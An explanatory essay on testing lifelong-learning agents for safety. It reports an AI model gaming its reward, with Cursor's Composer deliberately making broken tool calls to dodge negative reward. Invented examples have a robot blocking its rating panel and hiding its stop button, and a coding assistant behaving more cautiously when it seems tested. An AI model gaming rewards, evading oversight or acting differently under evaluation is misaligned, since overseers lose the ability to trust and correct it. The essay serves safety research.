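# Testing the safety of lifelong learning agents: the missing benchmarks and how to build them

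## Lifelong agents and four ways they can become unsafe while learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers usually train the agent, stop its learning, test it and then deploy it. A lifelong agent keeps learning from experience throughout its deployment. *Lifelong Agents*, the abstract for a 2026 workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, uses the term for systems that learn, align with human values and improve themselves throughout their working lives. It lists shared evaluation methods among the things the field has yet to establish. An agent that passed a safety test in January has learned other things by June, and some of them may have changed the behaviour that was tested.

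### The basic terms

At each time step, the agent observes part of the state of its environment (such as where things are and what is moving), picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into a probability for each possible action. Learning means changing the policy so that the agent receives more reward over time.

Researchers mostly cut this stream into episodes, which are stretches of interaction that end with a reset. A reset is an outside intervention that returns the environment to a starting state and erases the effects of everything the agent did. For example, a Go program gets an empty board after every game. Even benchmarks for continual learning, such as Continual World, mostly reset the environment at short intervals. A lifetime, by contrast, is one uninterrupted run of a learning agent, from its start to the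 end of the test.

Some limits should hold however much reward there is for breaking them. Researchers write such a limit as a constraint, with a cost signal $c_t$ of its own beside the reward $r_t$. The agent then has to

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

that is, collect as much reward as it can expect while the expected total cost stays at or below a limit $d$. A single blended score would hide a trade between the two, since enough good work could pay for any amount of damage.

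A simulated household robot illustrates these terms. It is an invented example, not based on any experiment. The robot lives a single lifetime in one house that is never reset, so a mug that breaks on day 3 is still broken on day 300. Its task is tidying: books go to the shelf, toys to the box, and dishes to the kitchen. A rule forbids tipping a mug, and the simulator records a cost of 1 each time a mug tips over, however tidy the living room is. Reward comes from a rating panel on the kitchen wall, where the resident enters a mark from 1 to 5 every evening. The robot adjusts its policy after each mark. It has a stop button on its back.

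### Agents that never stop learning

A program can adjust its internal numbers for years without changing its behaviour, so "still learning" needs a definition. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines it in terms of behaviour, starting from a set of fixed behaviours called the basis, $\Lambda_B$. For a neural network, the basis can be every possible setting of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A learning rule $\sigma$ picks one member of the basis for each history of actions and observations, so a learning agent amounts to a series of switches among fixed behaviours. If no possible history leads the agent to settle on one member for good, it is a continual learning agent relative to that basis. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), which adopts this framework, adds that an agent stops learning when it adopts one of the fixed behaviours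 permanently. Informally, a problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if "the best agents never stop learning".

Abel and colleagues' worked example is a grid world with ten hidden variants. At every step the world has a 0.001 chance of switching to another variant, with different walls and rewards, and the agent cannot see which one is active. They ran two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring. In one version each new experience always moved the estimate by the same fraction, while in the other that fraction shrank to zero, so the estimates converged. Over 250 runs the version that kept learning earned more reward on average, which they rightly call unsurprising.

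In such a problem, no member of the basis is optimal, so a safety tester can't wait for a finished policy and certify it. Abel and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent can ever settle into a given set of behaviours. Whether an agent counts as a continual learner also depends on the choice of basis. Their framework measures performance by reward alone, since they assume that a reward function captures all of an agent's relevant goals. It doesn't cover a rule against tipping mugs that has its own cost signal, so an agent could be optimal in their sense and still break that rule throughout its life.

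### Where a deployed agent can change

The household robot changes its weights, but agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also change in other places. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places where change can occur. An agent can accumulate information in its context, the text of the current session, which vanishes when the session ends. It can write to an external store, such as saved memories or files of skills, and read from it in later sessions without changing its weights. Or experience can modify its weights.

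Agents that change through context or through a store are in wide commercial use. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe changes to weights as "under research", which as of late 2026 is about right for the largest models but wrong for some specialised products. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI still sell numbered versions. TecAdmin's roundup *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and three Gemini 4 models, and gives Fable 5.2 a knowledge cutoff of June, five months before its release. This is consistent with weights that stay fixed between releases, though the evidence is indirect. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026) explains that praising a model in a chat does not change the model.

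The clearest exception is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that collects billions of tokens from live use, turns users' reactions into reward and updates all the weights. The updated model is released after test suites check it for regressions. A round takes about five hours, so each user still uses a fixed model for a few hours at a time. In a comparison with live users, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, which gives Cursor a clear commercial motive for training this way.

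Other firms move more slowly. The startup Trajectory retrains open models on its customers' feedback. Its users include Harvey and Rogo, according to UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round*, which relays a TechCrunch report. MediaPost reports that Trajectory retrains weekly and aims for hourly updates. Engram, which builds models around a single organisation's knowledge, has early partnerships and a Microsoft 365 pilot, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. Models that edit their own weights are further off. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a preprint, not yet replicated, in which the best gain was 6.6 percentage points on maths problems. The three smaller models tested either made no edit or broke themselves.

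Researchers disagree about whether memory should count as continual learning. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, reserves the term for changes to weights, because anyone can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. For testing, Pacchiardi and colleagues' broader definition, which includes memory, seems better. A saved note that tells an agent to skip a confirmation step changes what the agent does later, and a tester who looked only at the weights would miss it.

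### The four failures

An agent loses a constraint when later learning makes it respect a limit less well. The household robot keeps clear of mugs in its first month. It then learns a faster route past the coffee table, and its evening marks go up, but it knocks over a mug every few days. Constraint retention is how well an agent still respects a constraint after learning other things. Benchmarks that score forgetting, the loss of performance on an earlier task after later learning, can miss this decline entirely because the robot's tidying has improved. Language models may fail in the same way. Oxford AIGI points out that a model's learned refusal of harmful requests is stored in the same weights that later learning overwrites, with "no firewall" between safety and capability.

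Value drift is an unsanctioned change in what an agent acts to achieve, caused by learning or accumulated experience. Suppose the robot at first puts things where the resident wants them. Clear floors also make driving easier, and over the months the robot comes to favour clear floors even when she wants something else. It pushes her reading glasses behind the sofa when it could as easily have put them on the table. Value drift could have several causes, including poor generalisation and an agent's reflection on its own aims.

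A fall in the evening marks would not establish value drift, because other changes could lower them in the same way. If the robot carries the glasses towards the table and drops them on the way, it has lost a skill but is still pursuing the same goals. If the resident uses the agreed settings menu to make clear floors the top priority, the new behaviour is an approved update. If a grandchild moves in and the resident now wants the toys left out, her wishes have changed, but the robot may not have. The robot is then doing the wrong thing, but its learning is not at fault, and the remedy is to tell it what she now wants. A test for value drift therefore needs a record of the robot's choices, what the resident wants, which updates she approved and what the robot is still able to do.

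The reward channel is the physical or software path that carries the reward signal to the agent, here the panel and its link to the robot. Reward-channel corruption occurs when something alters or influences this channel so that the reward received no longer reflects the intended objective. In a crude case, the robot presses 5 itself. It could also do something subtler, such as parking in front of the panel after a bad day so that nobody can enter a low mark.

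Cursor's engineers saw a problem similar to the parked robot. Their model, Composer, works by calling tools, for example to read a file, and the training pipeline at first discarded any example with an invalid call. A discarded example could never bring a negative reward, so the model learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. They also saw the model ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward formula did not penalise it for code it never wrote. In that second case, the channel carried the reward correctly, but the formula was wrong. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with live users than in a simulator, and that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. That is plausible for tricks that users or engineers notice.

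Oversight is people's ability to inspect, correct, interrupt and stop the agent, and the agent's learning can weaken it. When someone presses the stop button, the robot loses an afternoon of tidying and scores a point or two lower that evening. After enough presses, it has learned to work with its back to the wall, where the button still works but is hard to reach. Oversight can also weaken without the agent avoiding it. Developers calibrate their monitors on the released version of a system, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note, and a monitor tuned to the old behaviour may miss behaviour the agent learns later.

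### Why a safety evaluation expires

An agent can be free of all four failures when it is tested and develop any of them later. Oxford AIGI bases a general argument on this. Today's language models are trained, frozen, evaluated and then deployed, so the public uses the same model M that an institute tested, and the institute's report stays valid until the next version. Once a model learns in use, it becomes M′ and then M″, and the report on M no longer covers the model people are using.

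The post illustrates this with a story that involves no attacker. CodeBot is an imagined coding assistant whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. It passes its tests, including one that checks whether it refuses to write malware. Over six months it picks up exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. Most users who push back on a refusal are honest, so updates that favour user satisfaction make it refuse less. It may also become more cautious in any exchange that resembles a formal test.

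CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the post reports no measured drift. The argument doesn't depend on such measurements, because a test result describes only the agent as it was when tested. How quickly the result becomes outdated, which Oxford AIGI describes as a half-life, can only be estimated by measuring an agent repeatedly as it learns. If an agent's updates kept its behaviour within known bounds, an old result might stay valid for years, and the post lists limits on drift among its possible remedies.

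Cursor retests after every update to catch regressions. Pacchiardi and colleagues think this approach works for a system that learns a sequence of well-defined tasks, but is impossible for a general-purpose one that learns separately for each user. A retest also gives the agent another experience to learn from. Pacchiardi and colleagues would instead put a system through long controlled runs, pause its learning at intervals to measure it, and use the results to forecast how deployed copies will change. They acknowledge that the forecasts could fail, because small differences in experience may grow exponentially into large differences in behaviour, and because a system may settle into any of several separate regimes, only some of which appear in the test runs. Two household robots with the same certificate could therefore come to behave very differently in homes with different residents.

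### The objection that it is too early

Even so, safety benchmarks for lifelong agents may be premature, since a benchmark built today might measure a mechanism that nobody deploys. Oxford AIGI concedes that continual learning at scale has not reached frontier models, and calls it "pretty far by AI timelines". Customers may also prefer models that don't keep learning. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at the company, says that "modern AI relies on static weights to build trust", since a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users. Weight updates may even be unnecessary. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* presents the argument that if a new employee needs six months to become useful, as people often say, a long enough context window could hold those six months.

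The long-context case gives the objection little support. An agent with six months of work in its context behaves differently from the one that started, so fixed weights don't keep a first-day certification valid. Stored memories cause the same problem in products already on sale. Composer's weights can change several times a day, and its engineers have already had to correct two faults in its reward.

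Forecasts are a weaker reply to the objection. Transformer quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as predicting that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, but the flagship models of that November still came as numbered versions. The case for starting now does not depend on his being right. Designing a test that follows an agent over a long lifetime, running it and finding its flaws all take time, and a field that waits until such agents are common will deploy them untested. The objection still holds on one point, which is whether results transfer from one kind of agent to another. A small simulated robot that follows its mug rule for a year is hardly evidence that a language-model agent with a million tokens of context will follow its own rules. Researchers can use such a robot to find out which test procedures work, but its scores apply only to the robot.

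## Auditing what current benchmarks measure

A benchmark's score changes only when a quantity in its formula changes, so one way to audit a benchmark is to write out the formula and check which of the four failures would affect the score. Continual World is a good first case because researchers still build on it and its formulas are short.

### Continual World and its three scores

*Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) uses ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, including closing a faucet, placing an object on a shelf and unplugging a peg, and runs the sequence twice. Each of the twenty stages lasts one million steps, and the whole run takes about 100 hours on an eight-core machine. Every episode starts with the objects in new random positions, and it counts as a success if the relevant object, such as the peg, ends up close enough to its goal.

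The agent gets more help than a deployed one would. It receives a signal when each stage begins, and its neural network has a separate output layer, called a policy head, for each stage. All stages share the layers underneath. When the faucet task returns after ten other stages, the agent starts it with an untrained head. If the shared layers did not retain a rule that applies to every task, such as keeping clear of mugs, the agent would have to relearn it at each stage.

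All three scores come from one measurement, $p_i(t)$, the success rate on stage $i$ at time $t$. Researchers can take it at any time, including while the agent is training on something else. With $N = 20$ stages of $\Delta = 1$ million steps and a total length of $T = N\Delta$, the average performance at the end is

$$P(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(T).$$

Forgetting compares the success rate at the end of a stage's own training with the rate at the end of the whole run:

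$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p_i(i\Delta) - p_i(T)\big].$$

Forward transfer measures how much earlier learning speeds up later learning. Let $\text{AUC}_i$ be the average success rate during stage $i$'s own million steps, and $\text{AUC}_i^b$ the same average for an agent that learns only that task, from scratch. Then

$$\text{FT}_i = \frac{\text{AUC}_i - \text{AUC}_i^b}{1 - \text{AUC}_i^b},$$

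and the reported score is the mean over all stages. It is zero if the earlier tasks made no difference and negative if they got in the way.

These scores separate good learning methods from bad ones. An agent that kept training with nothing to protect its old skills finished with an average performance of 0.05 and forgetting of 0.73. PackNet, a method that freezes part of the network after each task, reached 0.80 with no measurable forgetting. But its forward transfer was only 0.19, and Wołczyk and colleagues estimate that an agent that remembered everything useful should reach at least 0.46. They also tuned each method's settings to maximise average performance, so the tuning gave no weight to anything the average leaves out.

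### Two agents with the same scores

Suppose two agents learn a shortened sequence of two tasks, closing a faucet and then closing a window, with a mug on the table between the arm and its target. The numbers here are invented. In the first million steps, both agents' success at the faucet rises steadily from 0 to 0.8, as it would for an agent that learned only this task, so forward transfer is 0. In the second million, practice with the faucet helps, and success at the window rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.8, averaging 0.55. An agent starting from scratch would average 0.4, so forward transfer for the window is $(0.55 - 0.4)/(1 - 0.4) = 0.25$. Meanwhile, success at the faucet falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

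Both agents have an average performance of $(0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7$, forgetting of $(0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1$ and forward transfer of $(0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125$. But one agent steers around the mug, and the other tips it over in every episode. If an episode lasts 500 steps, the second agent tips the mug 4,000 times in two million steps. Their scores are equal because every formula takes only $p_i$ as input, and $p_i$ depends on where the faucet handle and the window end up. Continual World has no cost term that could record the tipped mugs.

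Counting broken mugs would fix this example, but the forgetting formula also uses measurements of each task from only two moments. An agent whose success rate at the faucet task fell to 0.2 halfway through the window task and then recovered to 0.8 would have a forgetting score of zero. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, describe this temporary drop, known as the stability gap, and recommend measuring performance throughout a transition. A temporary drop may not matter much for a skill, but it matters for a constraint because the mugs broken during the drop stay broken.

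### Worlds that do not restart

Some newer benchmarks have no episodes. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh et al., 2025) introduces AgarCL, which is based on the online game Agar.io. The player steers a circular cell around an arena and grows by absorbing food pellets and smaller cells. If a larger cell absorbs the agent, the agent returns with a mass of 25, but the arena does not restart and the larger cell keeps the mass it gained. The agent's own growth changes the task, without any announcement. A cell's speed is $100/\text{mass}^{0.439}$, so a cell of mass 1,000 moves about a fifth as fast as a new one. It also has a wider field of view.

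In the harder settings of this world, an agent has to keep learning to maintain its performance. Mohamed and colleagues took policies from their best learning method after 32 and 48 million steps and ran them without further training, and in those settings alone, performance collapsed over time. The reward at each step is the change in the agent's mass, and the researchers also use mass as the score. An agent could break any rule a tester cared about without lowering its score, as long as it grew. The other players follow hand-coded strategies, and none of them supervises the agent.

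EARL, a 2022 suite of robot tasks, comes close to this arrangement. As Meinert and colleagues describe it, agents work for long stretches between occasional resets and receive goals but no signal that the task has changed.

Meinert and colleagues set out ten desirable properties for agents that learn continually. The first concerns the test conditions, under which the agent should learn online, in one uninterrupted lifetime, without announced task boundaries. The others cover capabilities such as retaining old skills while staying able to learn new ones, remembering over long delays, predicting the results of actions and coordinating several plans. They rate nineteen benchmarks and conclude that none tests all the behavioural properties in one agent under those conditions. The review has no category for constraints, the reward channel or oversight.

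Their ninth desideratum, on weighing outcomes against each other, comes nearest to safety. It includes an argument that anyone designing a safety benchmark should know. Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future, so that a consequence $d$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^d$ of its full size, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. An agent choosing between a safe plan worth nothing and a plan that brings a benefit $B$ now and an unavoidable penalty $C$ later will take the risky plan whenever

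$$B > \gamma^d C.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a delay of 1,000 steps, the penalty has to be about 23,000 times the benefit before the agent declines. Scoring the long-run average reward instead doesn't help, because a single harm barely changes a long enough average. Meinert and colleagues conclude that an explicit constraint is more appropriate than an arbitrary penalty for an outcome that should be avoided whenever it might occur.

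Meinert and colleagues don't carry this conclusion into the benchmark they propose, a grid world scattered with coloured beans. The agent has to eat to keep up its food and water levels, and it earns reward by following a slowly moving band of light. A salty bean provides food at once but takes away water ten steps later. Eaten beans never grow back, and the world never resets. Eating a bitter bean takes away 10 points of reward, which the agent could earn back with ten steps in the brightest light, so the act is penalised but breaks no rule. The simulator calculates the reward where the agent can't tamper with it, and nobody in the world can interrupt the agent. The benchmark hasn't been properly tested, because Meinert and colleagues leave the comparison of agents to future work.

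The bean world would be easy to adapt into a safety test. A bean's colour always indicates the same flavour, but each region uses its own set of colours, and some colours turn up again in regions far apart. A tester could count a violation whenever the agent eats a bitter bean of a colour it has already tried. The first bite might be unavoidable, but another after a long time among other colours would suggest that the agent had forgotten what it learned. The proposed logs already record what the agent eats, so adding this constraint to a world without resets would take little work.

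### Benchmarks that score costs

Separate cost signals are standard in safe reinforcement learning, which studies agents that must respect limits. Safety Gymnasium, a widely used suite from 2023, gives simulated robots a reward for tasks such as reaching a goal and a cost for entering hazardous areas or exceeding a speed limit. Each task stays the same throughout training, and every episode ends with a reset. The suite therefore tests whether an agent can learn a rule, but not whether it still follows the rule after learning something else.

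*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, April 2026) combines safety costs with changing tasks. In two of its three environments, a simulated robot runs under a speed limit. Every million steps it loses or regains legs, so it has to learn to run again. The third, Safe Continual World, adapts the robot arm from Continual World. The arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, for two million steps each, and then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, or 90 if it is lying flat. The agent receives a signal when the task changes, and the simulator resets the objects every 500 steps.

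Their formal definition of the problem includes what a safety tester would want, since it requires the agent to keep its expected cost below a limit on the current task and on every earlier one, but their scores measure less than that. Total cost is the sum of the costs an agent causes on a task during training, divided by the number of times it visited the task. Suppose one agent causes 10 units of cost on its first visit to the faucet and none on its return, while another causes none at first and 10 on its return. Both have a total cost of 5 per visit, although the first has learned the rule and the second has lost it. The separate forgetting score uses reward or task success, not cost. Neither published score therefore measures constraint retention, though it could be calculated from the raw data.

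In the running tasks, a low cost can also mean that the agent is incompetent. A robot that has barely learned to run won't exceed a speed limit, as Coursey and colleagues acknowledge, so its cost means little unless its reward is reported too.

Some tests keep a robot's speed limit constant even when it loses a leg. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) argues that a fixed limit can become obsolete as conditions change, and proposes a method that tightens limits when it forecasts trouble. In a simulated motorway merge, which included conditions the agent had not met before, the method led to fewer violations than fixed limits. This is a training method, not a benchmark. To judge it fairly, a benchmark would have to record which limit applied at each moment and who or what set it.

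AI Safety Gridworlds, which researchers at DeepMind released in 2017, covers a wider range of failures with eight small grid puzzles. In one, the agent can step onto a square that makes every tomato plant look watered, and it then collects reward for dry plants. Another has a supervisor who punishes a shortcut but is present only some of the time, and a third has a button that disables an interruption. A score hidden from the agent measures how well it does what the designers wanted, so researchers can notice when reward rises and that score doesn't. However, each puzzle restarts after a short episode, and nothing the agent learns in one puzzle carries over to the next. The suite can therefore show that a learning method is prone to tampering or to avoiding interruption, but not that a well-behaved agent became worse after months of other work.

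### Agents that learn through memory

The newest safety benchmarks test language-model agents that store what they learn in notes and skills. *PerMemSafe* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that build up memories of a particular user. An answer that is harmless for most people may be dangerous for that user. An invented example is a fasting plan for someone who mentioned an eating disorder weeks earlier. The strongest agent tested was safe only about half the time. This single rate doesn't show whether the accumulated memories made the agent less safe or whether it was never able to infer that an answer would be dangerous for a particular user.

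A comparison between an agent before and after it learns would answer that question. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, build their benchmark around one. They define safety, $J_{\text{safe}}$, as the expected share of tasks on which an agent respects the constraint attached to the task. If $A_0$ is the agent at the start and $A_K$ the same agent after $K$ updates to its own instructions, memory or skills, then learning has made it less safe when

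$$J_{\text{safe}}(A_K) < J_{\text{safe}}(A_0).$$

The agent works as a personal assistant for a fictional user, with access to 89 files, including emails, calendars and bank records. In the first part of each of the 48 task sequences, the agent handles ordinary requests, gets feedback on whether it completed them, and can rewrite parts of itself. Das and colleagues then switch off the updates and give it new tasks, each of which it could complete safely. In their example, feedback on an early task leads the agent to adopt a new operating rule. The rule helps on that task, but on a later one it leads the agent to disclose access information that the recipient didn't need. A copy of the agent that never updated itself keeps the information private.

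Across three language models, the agents that updated themselves completed more of the later tasks than their unchanged copies in all but one comparison. In every comparison, they also had safety failures that a judge traced to the updates, while the unchanged copies stayed safe. These results show that harmless-looking experience can make an agent unsafe, but not how often it does. Das and colleagues keep only safety tests that the unchanged agent passes, then reword the tasks to find cases where the updated agent fails and the unchanged one doesn't. The unchanged agent's clean record is partly due to this selection. They liken the search to red teaming, in which testers look for failures on purpose. Another weakness is that one model, Kimi K2.5, judges all the runs, including its own.

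*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a simpler design in which simulated household agents gather experience on 269 harmless tasks and then face 269 different, hazardous ones. Both sets are fixed in advance, so the result is easier to interpret as a rate, although it covers only the hazards in the second set.

*DomusMind*, by Xu, Wan and Xue, comes closest to the household robot. Its smart-home agent works in a persistent loop while the resident's preferences change and devices become less reliable. According to the 2026 poster, the agent can carry out a command, ask the resident to confirm it, delay or do nothing at each step, and the measures include safety and the burden on the user. Its "preference drift" is a change in the resident, as when the grandchild moves in, so *DomusMind* can show whether an agent keeps up with her wishes but not whether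 the agent's own goals have changed.

### Which cells remain empty

The table below puts these benchmarks side by side. A dash marks a point that a benchmark's published abstract or poster leaves open.

| Benchmark | Does the agent learn during the test? | Resets | Are boundaries announced? | Cost signal | Can the agent affect the reward channel? | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual World, Wołczyk and colleagues | Yes | Every episode | Yes | None | No | None |
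| AgarCL, Mohamed and colleagues | Yes | Only the agent's body | No boundaries | None | No | None |
| EARL, as described by Meinert and colleagues | Yes | Occasional | No | None | No | None |
| Bean world, proposed by Meinert and colleagues | Yes | None | No | None; harm lowers the reward | No | None |
| Safety Gymnasium | Yes | Every episode | Task never changes | Yes | No | None |
| AI Safety Gridworlds | Yes | Every episode | Mostly fixed tasks | Hidden score | Yes, in one puzzle | Scripted, in two puzzles |
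| Safe Continual World, Coursey and colleagues | Yes | Every 500 steps | Yes | Tilt of the mug | No | None |
| DomusMind, Xu and colleagues | Adapts to drift | None | — | Safety measured | — | Resident confirms some actions |
| PerMemSafe, An and colleagues | Accumulates memories | — | — | Safety rate | — | — |
| SEABench, Das and colleagues | Before the safety tests only | Separate session for each safety test | Each task is a separate request | Safety rating, hidden from the agent | Possibly, through the judge; not scored | None, though some tests concern authorisation |

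Continual reinforcement learning has had a safety benchmark since April 2026 at the latest, and for slightly longer if we count the damaged running robot that Coursey's group proposed in an earlier paper. Language-model agents now have safety benchmarks too, SEABench and PerMemSafe.

No reinforcement-learning benchmark in the table has both a separate cost signal and a world that never resets. DomusMind may have the equivalent for smart-home agents, depending on how it scores safety. The benchmark with the clearest "yes" for the reward channel is a nine-year-old puzzle that restarts after a few dozen moves. In SEABench, a language model reads the agent's work and returns the feedback, so an agent might learn to tailor its work to that model, but Das and colleagues don't score whether it does.

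The overseer column has almost as few entries. DomusMind's agent can ask for confirmation, and one of SEABench's four types of harm is a weakening of the conditions, such as authorisation, under which the agent will act. Both concern whether an agent asks before acting, not whether someone can still interrupt or correct it after it has been learning for a long time. The gridworld puzzles do involve interruption, but they don't run over a long lifetime. Value drift has no column because none of the ten benchmarks scores it. This audit covers only those ten, and a suitable test of reward tampering or oversight may well exist elsewhere in the literature.

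Coursey and colleagues filled one gap by putting a mug on a table and measuring its angle. Filling the other gaps requires more changes to the simulated world. To test the reward channel, the simulation must deliver the reward through something the agent can reach, like the rating panel on the kitchen wall. To test oversight, it must include a person, or a program acting as one, who sometimes presses stop. Both tests also require the world to keep running afterwards, because a reset would move the robot away from the panel before anyone noticed that it had been staying there.

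## Removing the resets that hide failures

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that most simulated environments restart every 100 to 1,000 steps, which leaves a robot on its own for a few seconds or minutes at a time. A household robot has to work on its own for months. Restarts hide failures from the tester and change what the agent learns. But they are hard to give up, because many learning methods depend on them and a world that never restarts offers fewer clean comparisons.

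### Damage repaired before it adds up

In Safe Continual World, the cost is 90 for every step that the coffee mug lies flat, and the simulator puts the mug back at the end of each 500-step episode. If the arm knocks it over at step 100, it lies there for 400 steps, which costs

$$90 \times 400 = 36{,}000.$$

The arm practises each task for two million steps. Suppose the simulator ran that phase without a break and nobody picked the mug up. The same spill would cost

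$$90 \times (2{,}000{,}000 - 100) \approx 180 \text{ million},$$

about 5,000 times as much for the same mistake.

The larger number mostly reflects how early the first accident happened. With resets, an arm that spilled at step 100 of every episode would do so 4,000 times and accumulate a cost of 144 million, which is still less than the cost of the single spill without resets. If that single spill happened 100 steps before the end, its cost would be only 9,000. The total also can't show whether the arm would spill again, because a mug already on its side can't fall over. A benchmark without resets should therefore log each violation and its time as well as the running cost, and the tester should put out a second mug without clearing away the first.

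### Harm that arrives after the cut-off

Suppose the household robot leaves the fridge door ajar at noon, and the food would spoil overnight. If the simulator resets at one o'clock, the food never spoils and the log shows no failure.

*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured delays of this kind in language-model agents that used software tools to carry out long tasks in deliberately altered environments. Across 10,000 runs that ended in an unsafe act, the median gap between the agent's first use of the altered material and its first unsafe act was 37 actions, with the middle half between 20 and 66. Typically, an agent first used the altered material 23% of the way through a run and did something unsafe at 64%. A tester who stopped watching 20 actions after the first use would have missed about three-quarters of these failures.

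These agents did not learn during the runs. The figures cover only runs that went wrong, so they show how long failures were delayed, not how often they occurred. They probably understate how long delays can get, because the tasks took a median of 97 tool calls and a delay of 500 actions had little chance to show up. A lifelong agent might form a habit in March that does no harm until a guest arrives in July.

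### Familiar ground and traps

Frequent resets also keep an agent close to where it started. Sharma and colleagues compared where simulated robots went with and without frequent resets. With resets, the robots stayed near their starting positions and goals. Without them, a gripper meant to carry a mug to a coaster drifted into the corners of the table, and a four-legged robot wandered far from its targets.

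The gripper that had trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance when it started from positions spread evenly over the table, while two that had trained almost without resets lost 2% and 14.3%. A safety test that always starts the agent from the same positions likewise gives little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) measured how much standard learning methods depend on resets. They removed every reset from five simulated robot tasks and trained four widely used algorithms on each, with ten independent runs of three million steps. Then they repeated the training with random resets, at a probability of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 per step. They compared final reward rates after subtracting the rate earned by a robot that moves at random.

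For soft actor-critic (SAC), one of the four algorithms, random resets raised this margin by 1,384% in Swimmer, where a snake-like robot moves forward, by 201% in HumanoidStandup, where a robot gets up off the floor, and by 150% for a four-legged walker. In the two tasks with a robot arm, resets made little difference in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, without resets, the DDPG algorithm learned to reach a target but then failed catastrophically in half of the runs. Its average final performance was worse than random movement, so there was no margin to compare. Wan and colleagues used the best of the three reset rates for each comparison, which favours resets somewhat, but hardly enough to explain SAC's large gains.

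In HumanoidStandup, one robot without resets spent a long time in a small range of low positions. It was physically able to get up, but it didn't explore enough to learn how. A random reset would have freed it, and the tester would have seen only a brief dip in reward. A safety benchmark should count getting stuck as a failure, because a household robot wedged across a doorway is a hazard for as long as it stays there. A robot stuck on the floor also doesn't tip over any mugs, so it would score very well on that constraint.

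Learning without resets failed in Swimmer because of how the simulator reports the angle of the robot's front segment. It reports a running total, which drifted from 0 to −50 radians, about eight full turns, within the first million steps. The robot's posture is the same after eight full turns as before them, but the learner kept receiving values it had not received before. Wan and colleagues made the reading wrap around after each full turn, without changing the physics. The three algorithms that had gained most from resets then improved by between 347% and 1,608%.

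Deployed agents have counters that keep growing, such as hours in service or the number of log entries. An agent that learned to follow a rule while such a counter was below 500 might break it at five million, and a benchmark that resets the counter every 500 steps would not reveal this failure.

### What the agent learns from a reset

A reset can refill a resource, undo a change or rescue the agent, and if the agent isn't told about it, a stable world looks inconsistent. Meinert and colleagues give the example of an exhausted resource that silently reappears. An agent that has been through thousands of resets has good evidence that damage repairs itself. If the household robot trained in a simulator that restarts every night, each mug it broke was back on the table in the morning. It would enter its first real home with no experience of carelessness causing a shortage of mugs weeks later.

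The tester therefore has to remove resets from training as well as from the test, or at least give the agent time to learn that its new environment doesn't reset.

### Cut-offs inside the objective

An agent in a world that never restarts may still discount later harm almost to nothing. Solving Meinert and colleagues' inequality, $B > \gamma^d C$, for the delay $d$ between the benefit $B$ and the penalty $C$ gives

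$$d > \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

For $B = 1$, $C = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is about 687.3, so the agent takes the deal whenever the penalty is at least 688 steps away. With 500-step episodes, a reset would always come first and the harm would never appear in the log. Without resets the harm does appear, but the agent still has no reason to avoid it when it commits itself, because a penalty of 1,000 that is 688 steps away is discounted to slightly less than 1. A hundred steps before the penalty arrives, its discounted value is about 366, but by then it may be too late to avoid.

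Meinert and colleagues mention that the discount factor can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues for one more step. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ then plans as though each step had a 1% chance of being the last one that counts. Discounting therefore leaves an implicit reset in the agent's objective even after the tester removes resets from the environment.

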